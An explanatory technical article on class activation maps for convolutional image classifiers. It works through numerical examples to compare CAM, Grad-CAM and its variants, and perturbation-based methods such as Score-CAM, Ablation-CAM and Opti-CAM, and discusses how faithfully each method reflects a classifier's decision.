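# Class activation maps: how image classifiers' decisions are traced to image regions, and how the methods are compared

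## How a convolutional classifier reaches a class score

A class activation map is a heat map laid over a picture to mark the parts that led an image classifier to a particular class. If a classifier labels a photograph "tabby cat", the map for that class might be bright over the cat's face and dark over the sofa behind it. Software computes the map from numbers inside the classifier, so nobody has to outline the cat first. The original method, called CAM, dates from 2016. Its best-known successor, Grad-CAM, had more than 31,000 citations by July 2025, according to *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025).

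The same paper lists uses that include finding ships, insect pests and defects in buildings. Maps of this family are also common in medical imaging. The review *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found them in 48 of 78 studies. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of an explanation method, of which Grad-CAM alone made up 36.

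Class activation maps all reuse quantities that the classifier already computes to reach its answer, so this section follows a single photograph through ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015). They trained their networks on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

### From pixels to feature maps

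A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer slides filters, which are small blocks of weights, across these grids. At each position, the network multiplies each weight in the filter by the value underneath it, then adds up the products and a constant. The weights stay the same at every position. This operation is called convolution, and the grid of results is called a feature map. A layer has many filters, each of which produces its own feature map, or channel.

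For example, a 3 × 3 filter applied to a single grey-scale grid might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a patch of uniform grey, the products cancel and the result is 0. On a patch whose left column is all 10s (dark) and whose right column is all 200s (bright), the result is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. If the bright column is on the left instead, the result is −570. The filter therefore detects one kind of vertical edge, with the dark side on the left and the bright side on the right.

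A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows the convolution and replaces every negative value, including that one, with zero. Without a step like this between them, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution. In a real network, training sets the filters' weights, so nobody has to design them by hand. Filters in later layers work on the feature maps of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and parts of objects.

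Along the way the grids shrink. Some filters move two steps at a time instead of one (a stride of 2), which halves the width and height of the result. Pooling does something similar: ResNet-50 has an early layer that keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window, again with a stride of 2. As the grids get smaller, the number of feature maps goes up. These are the sizes that He and colleagues give for ResNet-50, with the block of pixels that corresponds to one cell at each stage:

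| Stage | Grid | Feature maps | Pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 × 2 |
| Second stage | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 × 4 |
| Third stage | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 × 8 |
| Fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 × 16 |
| Last stage | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 × 32 |

By the end, the network holds 2,048 different measurements at each of only 49 positions, so it has lost most of its spatial detail but measures many more features at each position.

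### How much of the photograph one cell depends on

Each cell of the last grid lines up with a block of 32 × 32 pixels, but its value depends on a far larger area, called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula for the width of this area. The width starts at 1, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers.

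In ResNet-50, the first filter is 7 pixels wide, so the receptive field after one layer is 7 pixels. The pooling layer adds (3 − 1) × 2, which makes 11, and the next 3 × 3 filter adds (3 − 1) × 4, which makes 19. Late layers add the most because each step on their grid spans many pixels. At the last convolutional layer, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the photograph. Even the top-left cell's receptive field extends past the right and bottom edges, so in principle any of the 49 cells can respond to any pixel. VGG-16, an older network also common in this literature, has a receptive field of 212 pixels, just short of the full image.

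A 7 × 7 heat map can still indicate position because the pixels in a receptive field do not all have equal influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this by counting paths. If a single row of pixels passes through two layers of filters, each three pixels wide with every weight equal to 1, the final cell depends on five pixels. The middle pixel reaches it by three paths, its neighbours by two each and the outermost pixels by one each. With more layers, this 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 pattern approaches a bell curve. The full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the part with substantial influence grows only with the square root of that number.

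The cleanest version of the proof covers simplified networks with no ReLU and with equal or random weights. In experiments that added ReLU, Luo and colleagues still found a nearly bell-shaped pattern, but the influential area widened during training. Treating a cell as representing its own block and the surroundings is therefore a fair approximation, but only an approximation. Some of a bright cell's value may come from pixels well outside the patch it highlights.

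### The head and the class scores

Everything after the last convolutional layer is called the head. In ResNet-50, the head first replaces each of the 2,048 feature maps with its mean, a step called global average pooling. A fully connected layer then computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes by multiplying every mean by a weight specific to that class, then adding the products and a constant. A feature map that responds to whiskers would presumably get a positive weight for "tabby cat" and a weight near or below zero for "fire engine".

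Class scores can be any number, positive or negative. To turn them into class probabilities, the network applies softmax, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total over all classes. If there were only three classes, with scores of 5 for cat, 3 for fox and 1 for sofa, softmax would give the cat about 87%, the fox 12% and the sofa 2%. If the fox's score then dropped to 1 and the other scores stayed the same, the cat's probability would rise to about 96%. A class's probability depends on the other classes' scores as well as its own, which is one reason why it matters whether a heat map explains the score or the probability.

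Other networks have a head that flattens the feature maps into one long list and feeds it to one or more fully connected layers, as in the design that Omae and Takahashi describe. With maps the size of ResNet-50's, that list would have 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries, each with its own weight, compared with 2,048 after global average pooling. Averaging makes whiskers in the top left cell count exactly as much as whiskers in the bottom right. Flattening keeps the cells separate, so the layer can count whiskers in one cell in favour of a class and ignore them in the other, or count them against it.

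The classifier's head discards the spatial grid, whether it averages each feature map or passes the maps through a fully connected layer. The convolutional layers before it apply the same weights at every position and place each result at the matching position in their output, which preserves the rough layout of the image. The last convolutional layer is the usual target layer, the one from which the heat map is computed, because it is the last layer whose values still correspond to image locations and it is close to the network's decision.

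### Gradients

Many methods measure how strongly a class score depends on a single cell of a feature map, usually with the gradient, which is the ratio of the change in the score to a small change in the cell. If raising the cell's value by 0.01 raises the cat score by 0.02, the gradient is 2. A negative gradient means that raising the cell lowers the score. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients for all 100,352 cells in a single backward pass from the score, so the cells don't have to be changed one at a time.

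ResNet-50's head averages the 49 cells of each feature map, so the gradient of a class score with respect to any cell is the class's weight for that map divided by 49. This gradient is the same for every cell in the map. In a head with several layers and ReLUs between them, the gradient can differ from cell to cell and from photograph to photograph.

A gradient describes only the effect of a small change. If a ReLU in the head has an input of −1, it outputs zero, and it still outputs zero when the input rises to −0.99, so the gradient through it is zero. But if the input rises to 2, the output changes. A zero gradient therefore does not rule out an effect from a larger change, such as the removal of a whole object.

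### The general recipe

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on these methods and write their common form as one formula. In the notation used here, for a class *c*:

heat map = ReLU( α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₖAₖ )

*A₁* to *Aₖ* are the feature maps of the target layer, and each α is a channel weight, a single number for how much the whole of its feature map counts towards class *c*. The method multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets any negative totals to zero. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph and colours it, typically from blue for low values to red for high.

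A small example with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells illustrates the calculation. The first map has 4 and 0 in its top row, 1 and 0 in its bottom row, and a channel weight of 0.5. The second has 0 and 3 in its top row, 0 and 2 in its bottom row, and a channel weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 and −3 in the top row and 0.5 and −2 in the bottom row. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the finished map is bright at the top left (2), faint at the bottom left (0.5) and blank on the right. The negative values on the right were evidence against the class, which the method discards even though −3 was the largest value in magnitude.

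For ResNet-50, stretching the map to the size of the input image turns 49 values into 50,176. The smooth contours come from interpolation between cells and do not show where an object's edge lies.

The methods differ mainly in how they set the channel weights. Some take them from the classifier's weights or from gradients, while others mask the image or remove feature maps and measure how the output changes. A few variants change the formula to weight every cell separately.

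### Faithfulness and localization

A heat map can be judged on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used, or on localization, which is how well it overlaps an object or lesion that people have marked. The two agree when the model relies on the object itself, but classifiers often rely on something else.

Technicians put a small marker in the corner of a chest X-ray to show which side of the patient is which, and the marker's style varies between hospitals. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive and negative X-rays from different sources. Their heat maps (saliency maps, a broader category than class activation maps) frequently highlighted these markers. Such a map looks wrong to a doctor, because the marker isn't a sign of lung disease. But when the researchers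 swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted accordingly, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The maps were poor at locating the disease, but they correctly showed a flaw in the classifier, which was using the markers to make its predictions.

The opposite failure is harder to notice. If the classifier relied on the marker but the map covered the lungs, the map would score well on localization and wrongly reassure the doctor about the model.

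A map can also be only partly faithful. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and made 7 × 7 class activation maps for it. On individual images, the maps highlighted the metal token in the corner, but the researchers had rescaled them for display to show only the most influential regions. Across 100 X-rays from one hospital system, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the system with at least 95% certainty. The token was real evidence but far from the only evidence, and a reader could not have known this from the coloured picture. However, some of those cells may have been responding to the token from a distance, because receptive fields extend beyond a cell's own block.

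Researchers do not always distinguish faithfulness from localization. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* classes only 22 of the 78 fetal ultrasound studies as reporting a quantitative evaluation of faithfulness. One of the most common measures in those 22 studies was the pointing game, which tests localization by checking whether the hottest point of a map falls inside a region that people have marked.

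## Heat maps weighted by classifier weights or gradients

CAM takes its channel weights directly from the classifier's last layer. Its successors compute them from gradients, which works on many more networks but is somewhat less precise.

### CAM: the same sum in a different order

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, a 2015 preprint that appeared at a conference the following year. CAM applies to classifiers whose head consists of global average pooling and one fully connected layer, as in ResNet-50.

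For a given class, let *wₖ* be the weight that the fully connected layer gives to feature map *k*. *Aₖ(i)* is the value of that map at cell *i*, *N* is the number of cells, and Σ stands for a sum. The head averages each feature map, then adds up the weighted averages:

class score = Σₖ wₖ × [ (1/N) Σᵢ Aₖ(i) ]

These steps involve only addition and multiplication by constants, so the order of the two sums makes no difference. Adding over the feature maps first gives:

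class score = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i) ]

The square brackets now hold one number for each cell. The grid of these numbers is the class activation map, and its mean is the class score.

A small example has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first has a 4 at the top left, the second has a 2 at the bottom right, and all other cells are zero. The class's weights are 2 for the first map and −1 for the second. The head averages each map, which gives 1 and 0.5, and computes a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. CAM multiplies the maps by their weights and adds them cell by cell, without averaging first. This gives 8 at the top left, −2 at the bottom right and zero in the other two cells. The mean of these four values is also 1.5.

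CAM splits the class score exactly among the cells of the last convolutional layer, but not among pixels, because the cells' receptive fields overlap. Zhou and colleagues pool by summing instead of averaging, so in their version the map's cells add up to the score. They also leave out the constant that a fully connected layer normally adds, because setting it to zero had little or no effect on accuracy. If a network averages and keeps the constant, the map's mean equals the score minus the constant, which is not tied to any location.

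Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" was bright over the round upper part and the map for "palace" over the flat part below.

Networks with other heads had to be altered before CAM could be applied to them. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG, two older classifiers, with a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and a single fully connected layer. They also removed layers from GoogLeNet to get a 14 × 14 grid instead of a 7 × 7 one. They then trained the altered networks further on ImageNet.

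*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* reports that altering a network to produce class activation maps usually lowers accuracy by 1–2%. That roughly matches the rise in top-5 error (how often the right class is missing from the network's five best guesses) for VGG and GoogLeNet. The share of wrong first guesses rose more, from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers brought AlexNet back down to 44.9%. The map also explains the altered network rather than the original classifier.

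### What the finished picture leaves out

Zhou and colleagues' formula has no ReLU, but the general recipe does. In the worked example, ReLU replaces the −2 with zero and leaves a single bright cell. The mean of the map rises from 1.5 to 2, and the map no longer shows that the bottom right corner lowered the score.

Rescaling hides more information, because software usually divides a map by its largest value before colouring it, so the brightest cell is always 1. Suppose another class has weights of 1 and −4 for the same two feature maps. Its score is 1 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, and its map has 4 at the top left and −8 at the bottom right. After ReLU and rescaling, this map is identical to the first class's map, with 1 at the top left and zero elsewhere, even though the first class has a positive score.

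### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to alter the network. Their software runs the photograph through the classifier and keeps the feature maps of the target layer. For the chosen class, it then computes the gradient of the class score, before softmax, with respect to every cell of every feature map. If *gₖ(i)* is the gradient at cell *i* of map *k*, the channel weight is the mean gradient over the map:

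αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ gₖ(i)

The rest follows the general recipe:

heat map(i) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i) )

In the worked example, the head averages four cells, so the gradient is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 at every cell of the first feature map and −1 ÷ 4 = −0.25 at every cell of the second. The channel weights are the averages of these gradients over each map, so they are also 0.5 and −0.25. Before ReLU, the Grad-CAM map has 2 at the top left and −0.5 at the bottom right, a quarter of CAM's 8 and −2. For any head of this type, Grad-CAM gives CAM's map divided by the number of cells, and that factor disappears when the software rescales the map.

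Grad-CAM's advantage over CAM is that it works on networks with other heads. It needs only a gradient, so it can be applied to an unmodified VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to networks that write captions or answer questions about a picture. Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, with no retraining. The VGG-16 they explained had a top-1 error of 30.38%, compared with 33.40% for the version rebuilt for CAM.

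Using the average gradient as each feature map's weight reproduces CAM's weights when the network has a pooled head. For other heads, Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as a "partial linearization" of the layers after the feature maps, meaning that it treats the score as changing linearly with each map. They also tried the largest gradient in each map instead of the mean. The error on a localization test rose only slightly, from 59.65% to 59.96%, and they suggested that a maximum is less robust to noise. In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) objected that the original paper never clearly explained the choice of the average gradient.

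The argument for ReLU is that a heat map should show what raises the class score, and that negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues left ReLU out, the localization error rose to 74.98%. This is good evidence that ReLU helps outline the object, but the negative values may still have played a part in the decision.

Reversing the sign of every gradient recovers some of the discarded evidence. The resulting map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident of the class, and Selvaraju and colleagues call it a counterfactual explanation. In the worked example, the channel weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and only the bottom right cell is bright.

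A finished map reveals little about the strength of the evidence for a class, as an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows. They made changes too small to see to a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals, although the network now gave both classes probabilities below 10⁻¹⁶. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, which it is for localization, but the two maps alone do not show that both probabilities were close to zero.

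### Where averaging goes wrong

Averaging the gradients loses no information with a pooled head, but it can with a head that flattens the feature maps. Suppose a single 2 × 2 feature map has a 3 at the top left, a 1 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. The head gives the cells weights of 2 and 1 in the top row and 0 and −1 in the bottom row. The top left cell contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the class score and the bottom right cell contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, so the score is 5.

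Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and produces a map with 1.5 at the top left and 0.5 at the bottom right. The map therefore highlights both cells, although the top-left cell raised the class score and the bottom-right cell lowered it.

Draelos and Carin (2020) explain in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that multiplying a whole feature map by one number can only preserve its pattern or reverse all its signs. If the head used one part of the map and ignored or penalised another, the scaled map doesn't show that difference.

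Most methods in this family are limited by using a single weight for each feature map. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) writes seven methods from the family in a common notation, and HiResCAM is the only one that doesn't have this limitation.

### Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM: one weight per feature map

Grad-CAM++ is designed to improve maps of photographs with several objects of the same class. For example, on a 7 × 7 grid, a near cat might activate nine cells of one feature map and a distant cat one cell of another. If every active cell has a value and a gradient of 1, and the gradient is zero elsewhere, Grad-CAM's channel weights are 9/49 and 1/49. The distant cat then appears nine times fainter on the map because it is small.

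Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

αₖ = Σᵢ aₖ(i) × ReLU( gₖ(i) )

aₖ(i) = D₂ / ( 2D₂ + D₃ Σⱼ Aₖ(j) )

*D₂* and *D₃* are the second and third derivatives of the class output with respect to cell *i*. In a ReLU network, the class score is piecewise linear, so these derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the fraction would be 0/0. Implementations avoid this by differentiating the exponential of the score. The fraction then simplifies to 1 / (2 + gₖ(i) Σⱼ Aₖ(j)), except at cells where the gradient is zero, which contribute nothing. For the two cats, the channel weights become 9/11 and 1/3, so the distant cat is about two and a half times fainter rather than nine times fainter. Eshghi and colleagues likewise credit the new weighting with better maps for multiple objects.

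The ReLU in the Grad-CAM++ formula prevents channel weights from being negative. As a result, a feature map that responds to dogs and lowers the cat score can no longer darken the dog in the map for "cat". Fu and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map was for, using 100 photographs that each contained two classes. Five people viewed detailed versions of the maps and picked the right class about 71% of the time for Grad-CAM but only 31% for Grad-CAM++. The panel was tiny, but the gap is large and in the direction we would expect from the formula.

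Fu and colleagues designed XGrad-CAM around two requirements. The first, sensitivity, is that a feature map's total contribution to the heat map should equal the drop in the class score when that feature map is set to zero. The second, conservation, is that the contributions of all the feature maps should add up to the class score.

They proved that in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, the class score equals the sum of gradient times value over all cells, plus a remainder that comes from the constants in later layers. On 1,000 images, they found that this remainder was small on average at the last convolutional layer of five well-known classifiers, though it was large in early layers. Removing one feature map also changed the gradients of the others only a little at the last layer. Ignoring both effects, the channel weight that meets the two requirements is:

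αₖ = Σᵢ [ Aₖ(i) / Σⱼ Aₖ(j) ] × gₖ(i)

This is still an average of the gradients, but each gradient is weighted in proportion to its cell's value, so gradients at empty cells have no effect. In the flattened example, the channel weight is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × (−1) = 1.25. The map has 3.75 at the top left and 1.25 at the bottom right. These add up to 5, the class score, whereas Grad-CAM's map adds up to 2.

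Fu and colleagues measured how far each method was from meeting the two requirements, sensitivity and conservation, on VGG-16. The sensitivity error was 31% for Grad-CAM and 8.5% for XGrad-CAM, and the conservation error was 30% and 5%, respectively. Grad-CAM++ had errors far above 100% on both, although these errors also count differences in overall scale, which would not affect the finished heat map.

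However, XGrad-CAM's map can have the correct total and still put the evidence in the wrong place. It gives 1.25 to the bottom right cell, even though that cell lowered the score by 1. After rescaling, the map is identical to Grad-CAM's. With many feature maps, the two methods can produce different pictures, because XGrad-CAM changes the weight of each feature map but not the pattern within it.

### HiResCAM and LayerCAM: one weight per cell

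HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

heat map(i) = ReLU( Σₖ gₖ(i) × Aₖ(i) )

In the flattened example, this gives 6 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right before ReLU, which are the amounts that the two cells contributed to the score. They match because, when the head is a single fully connected layer, the gradient at each cell is the layer's weight for that cell, so the products are the terms the layer adds up. Draelos and Carin compare this to reading a regression y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ are the inputs' contributions to a particular answer. Their guarantee does not extend to heads with several fully connected layers, where the gradient is only a local approximation.

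Draelos and Carin applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. In their examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for two findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network because of a fault in the explanation.

LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, also works cell by cell but keeps only the positive gradients:

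heat map(i) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU( gₖ(i) ) × Aₖ(i) )

Jiang and colleagues designed their method to give usable maps at earlier layers too, because the last layer's grid is too coarse to locate objects as precisely as they wanted. They were locating objects to provide training material for systems that outline them, so discarding the negative gradients was not necessarily a drawback.

LayerCAM can misrepresent how a cell affected the score. Suppose the flattened example had a second feature map that added 0.5 to the score at the bottom right cell. HiResCAM would add this to the −1 from the first feature map and get −0.5, which ReLU turns to zero. LayerCAM would drop the −1 before adding, so the cell would show 0.5 even though its net effect was to lower the score.

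The table below compares the methods on the original example, which has a single feature map and a class score of 5. The last two columns give the values before the final ReLU.

| Method | Weight applied to the feature map | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 everywhere | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 everywhere | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.25 everywhere | 3.75 | 1.25 |
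| HiResCAM | each cell's gradient | 6 | −1 |
| LayerCAM | each cell's gradient, if positive | 6 | 0 |

Many comparisons between these methods use classifiers on which several of them give essentially the same map. When the classifier has a pooled head and the target is the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM all give CAM's map, up to a constant factor. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all have such a head. For their experiments, Draelos and Carin built versions of a ResNet and a DenseNet without the pooling step, so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM could give different maps.

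Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM can still differ from CAM on these networks. If one feature map contributes 8 at some cell and another contributes −6, CAM shows their sum, 2, while LayerCAM leaves out the −6 and shows the equivalent of 8.

### Guided Grad-CAM

Some older methods trace gradients back to the pixels and produce fine detail. One of these, guided backpropagation, changes the backward pass so that only positive gradients continue through each ReLU, and only where the ReLU was active. Its images show whiskers and stripes clearly, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the images it produced for the classes "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical.

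Guided Grad-CAM stretches the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture. For "tiger cat", the dog fades out and the cat's stripes, ears and eyes remain. The fine detail comes from the guided backpropagation picture, which barely depends on the class, so only the coarse outline is specific to "tiger cat". Sharp stripes in the result are therefore weak evidence that the network used the stripes to choose "tiger cat" over another class.

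### Saturation

Every method based on gradients can miss a feature that affects the score only when the feature changes a lot. This problem is called saturation. Suppose that *x* measures how strongly a network detects whiskers, and that the head gives the cat class a score equal to *x* up to a limit of 1, which a ReLU network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). If *x* is 3, the score is 1 and small changes in *x* don't affect it, so the gradient is zero. Yet if the whiskers disappeared and *x* dropped to 0, the score would also fall to 0.

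HiResCAM's cell-by-cell approach doesn't help here, because it multiplies the feature by the same zero gradient that Grad-CAM averages. Redundant features cause a related problem. If whiskers and ears each contribute 2 to a total capped at the same limit of 1, both have a gradient of zero, and removing either one leaves the score unchanged. The network's dependence on them shows only when both are removed.

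Judging by the sensitivity figures from Fu and colleagues, strong saturation of single feature maps seems to be uncommon in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. XGrad-CAM estimates the effect of removing a feature map by multiplying the map's gradients by its values, and at that layer the estimates differed from the true effects by 8.5% overall. But the test removed one feature map at a time, so it could not detect the case of the whiskers and ears. The approximation also becomes inaccurate in earlier layers.

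*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) addresses the problem by replacing each gradient with a term based on integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real photograph. In the whisker example, *x* would rise from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is ⅓. Multiplying this average by the total change of 3 gives 1, the full effect of the whiskers. The method requires a separate gradient computation for each step along the path, and its result depends on the choice of baseline.

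Gradient-based maps can also be noisy, because gradients can vary sharply between nearly identical images. A common remedy, described in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023), is to add random noise to several copies of the image and average the resulting maps. Smooth Grad-CAM++ applies this to Grad-CAM++. Pham also lists the problem of false confidence, where the feature map with the largest gradient-based weight is not the one that raises the network's confidence most. Checking for this requires rerunning the network with parts of the input or some of its feature maps changed, and several methods use the results of these runs as the weights.

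## Heat maps weighted by masking or removing feature maps

Rerunning the classifier with something masked or removed usually takes far more computation than computing a gradient, but it needs no backward pass. *Recipro-CAM* (Byun and Lee, 2022) points out that gradient-based methods do not work on networks exported to deployment formats such as ONNX and OpenVINO.

### Score-CAM: showing one region at a time

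Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) began *Score-CAM* with an example of Grad-CAM's false confidence. They masked a photograph with three of its feature maps in turn. The map covering the head had the largest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, but it raised the class output less than either of the other two, which had weights of 0.027 and 0.021.

Score-CAM replaces those weights with the results of the masking experiment:

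1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps of the target layer.
2. Stretch one feature map to the size of the photograph and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, so that areas where the feature map is low fade out.
4. Run the masked photograph and subtract the class output for a blank image from the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every feature map.
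6. Turn the results into channel weights with softmax, add up the weighted feature maps and apply ReLU.

Softmax makes every weight positive, so no feature map can subtract from the heat map, as in Grad-CAM++.

The heat map also depends on whether the class output is a score or a probability. For a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat, Wang and colleagues found that heat maps for the cat class highlighted both animals when they used class scores, but picked out the cat when they used class probabilities. However, probabilities work badly with step 6 because they differ by at most 1. After softmax, one weight can be at most *e* (about 2.7) times another, so the heat map is not far from a plain average of the feature maps. With class scores, a difference of 5 makes one weight about 148 times as large as another.

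Score-CAM's masks test regions of the photograph rather than the feature maps themselves. Two feature maps with the same pattern produce the same mask and get the same weight, even if one raises the class score in the classifier's head and the other lowers it.

Byun and Lee repeated one of the original Score-CAM examples, a photograph of a kite and a pigeon that ResNet-50 labelled "kite" with 97% probability. Score-CAM highlighted both birds, while Grad-CAM++ and their own method highlighted only the kite. They consider this a failure of Score-CAM, but say that Wang and colleagues presented it as a strength. It is impossible to tell from the picture alone which view is right, because the pigeon may have contributed to the score.

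### Ablation-CAM: removing one feature map at a time

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, test the feature maps themselves. Their method records the class score *y*, sets feature map *k* to zero, recomputes the score as *yₖ* and uses the relative fall as the channel weight:

αₖ = (y − yₖ) / y

In the worked example for CAM, a whisker map has a 4 at the top left and a class weight of 2, and a collar map has a 2 at the bottom right and a class weight of −1. The class score is 1.5. Removing the whisker map lowers the score by 2, to −0.5, so its channel weight is 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33. Removing the collar map raises the score by 0.5, to 2, so its channel weight is −0.5 ÷ 1.5 = −0.33. Before ReLU, the heat map has 5.33 at the top left and −0.67 at the bottom right.

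CAM gives 8 and −2 for the same cells, so the collar's value has shrunk in magnitude from a quarter of the whiskers' value to an eighth. With a pooled head, removing a feature map lowers the score by its class weight times its mean. High values in a feature map therefore count twice, once in its channel weight and again when that weight multiplies the map.

Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM performed similarly when Desai and Ramaswamy compared them on ResNet-50. When they kept only the 20% of pixels that each heat map ranked highest, the class probability fell by an average of 31.0% for Ablation-CAM and 31.7% for Grad-CAM. The gap was wider on VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers. With 30% of the pixels kept, the probability fell by 38.9% for Ablation-CAM and 43.4% for Grad-CAM.

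When the class score *y* is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of every weight, and the heat map highlights the evidence against the class. Using class probabilities instead avoids this because they are always positive.

Setting a whole feature map to zero may also put the network in a state it never encountered in training. *DecomCAM* (2024) reports that Ablation-CAM was an outlier on a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It suggests that zeroing feature maps may not suit large pretrained models, an explanation that is plausible but untested.

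### Keeping and removing can give opposite answers

Both methods can detect the saturated whiskers from the previous section, because removing the whiskers lowers the score from 1 to 0, and showing only the whiskers gives a score of 1.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM disagree when features interact. When whiskers and ears are redundant, as in the earlier example, Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of zero. Score-CAM gives weight to both, because showing either one alone produces the full score, if its masks separate them cleanly.

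Now suppose whiskers and ears each have a strength of 2 and the score is ReLU(whiskers + ears − 3), which is 1 when both are present. Either feature alone scores zero, so Score-CAM gives them the same weight as irrelevant background. Removing either lowers the score from 1 to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives weight to both. Methods based on Shapley values average a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, which covers both cases but takes more computation.

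### Recipro-CAM: keeping one position at a time

Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM give each feature map a single weight. Recipro-CAM instead tests positions. For each cell of the grid, it keeps the values of all feature maps at that cell, sets every other cell to zero and runs the head. The resulting class probability becomes the cell's value in the heat map. The method then rescales the heat map to range from 0 to 1.

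Recipro-CAM avoids the problem in the flattened example, where Grad-CAM brightened the bottom right cell even though that cell lowered the class score. Its separate runs produce class scores of 6 for the top left cell and −1 for the bottom right, the same values as HiResCAM.

With a pooled head, keeping one cell gives a class score equal to CAM's value at that cell divided by the number of cells, plus a constant. On ResNet-50's last layer, Recipro-CAM therefore recovers CAM's values by experiment, but then applies softmax, which makes each cell's value depend on the scores of other classes, and rescales the values instead of applying ReLU. In the flattened example, rescaling the class scores would give 1 at the top left, 0 at the bottom right and 0.14 at the two empty cells, so a small positive value in such a map does not mean that the cell supported the class.

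### Opti-CAM: searching for the best mask

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, search for the combination of feature maps that makes the best mask. Their software starts with a set of channel weights, adds up the weighted feature maps and turns the total into a mask. It runs the masked photograph, adjusts the weights to raise the class score and repeats. In symbols, it looks for the numbers *u₁* to *uₖ* that maximize:

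class score of [ photograph × mask( Σₖ softmax(u)ₖ Aₖ ) ]

Opti-CAM, like Score-CAM, uses softmax to keep the channel weights positive. It searches for the weights using gradients, which measure how the masked photograph's score responds to changes in them. Because it evaluates the weighted channels together, it can find features, such as whiskers and ears, that raise the score only in combination.

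A mask can produce a high score without showing what led to the original decision. On ResNet-50, Opti-CAM's masks raised the class probability above its value for the full photograph in 92.8% of images. Some of that gain could come from hiding a distracting object, such as a dog next to the cat when the class is "cat".

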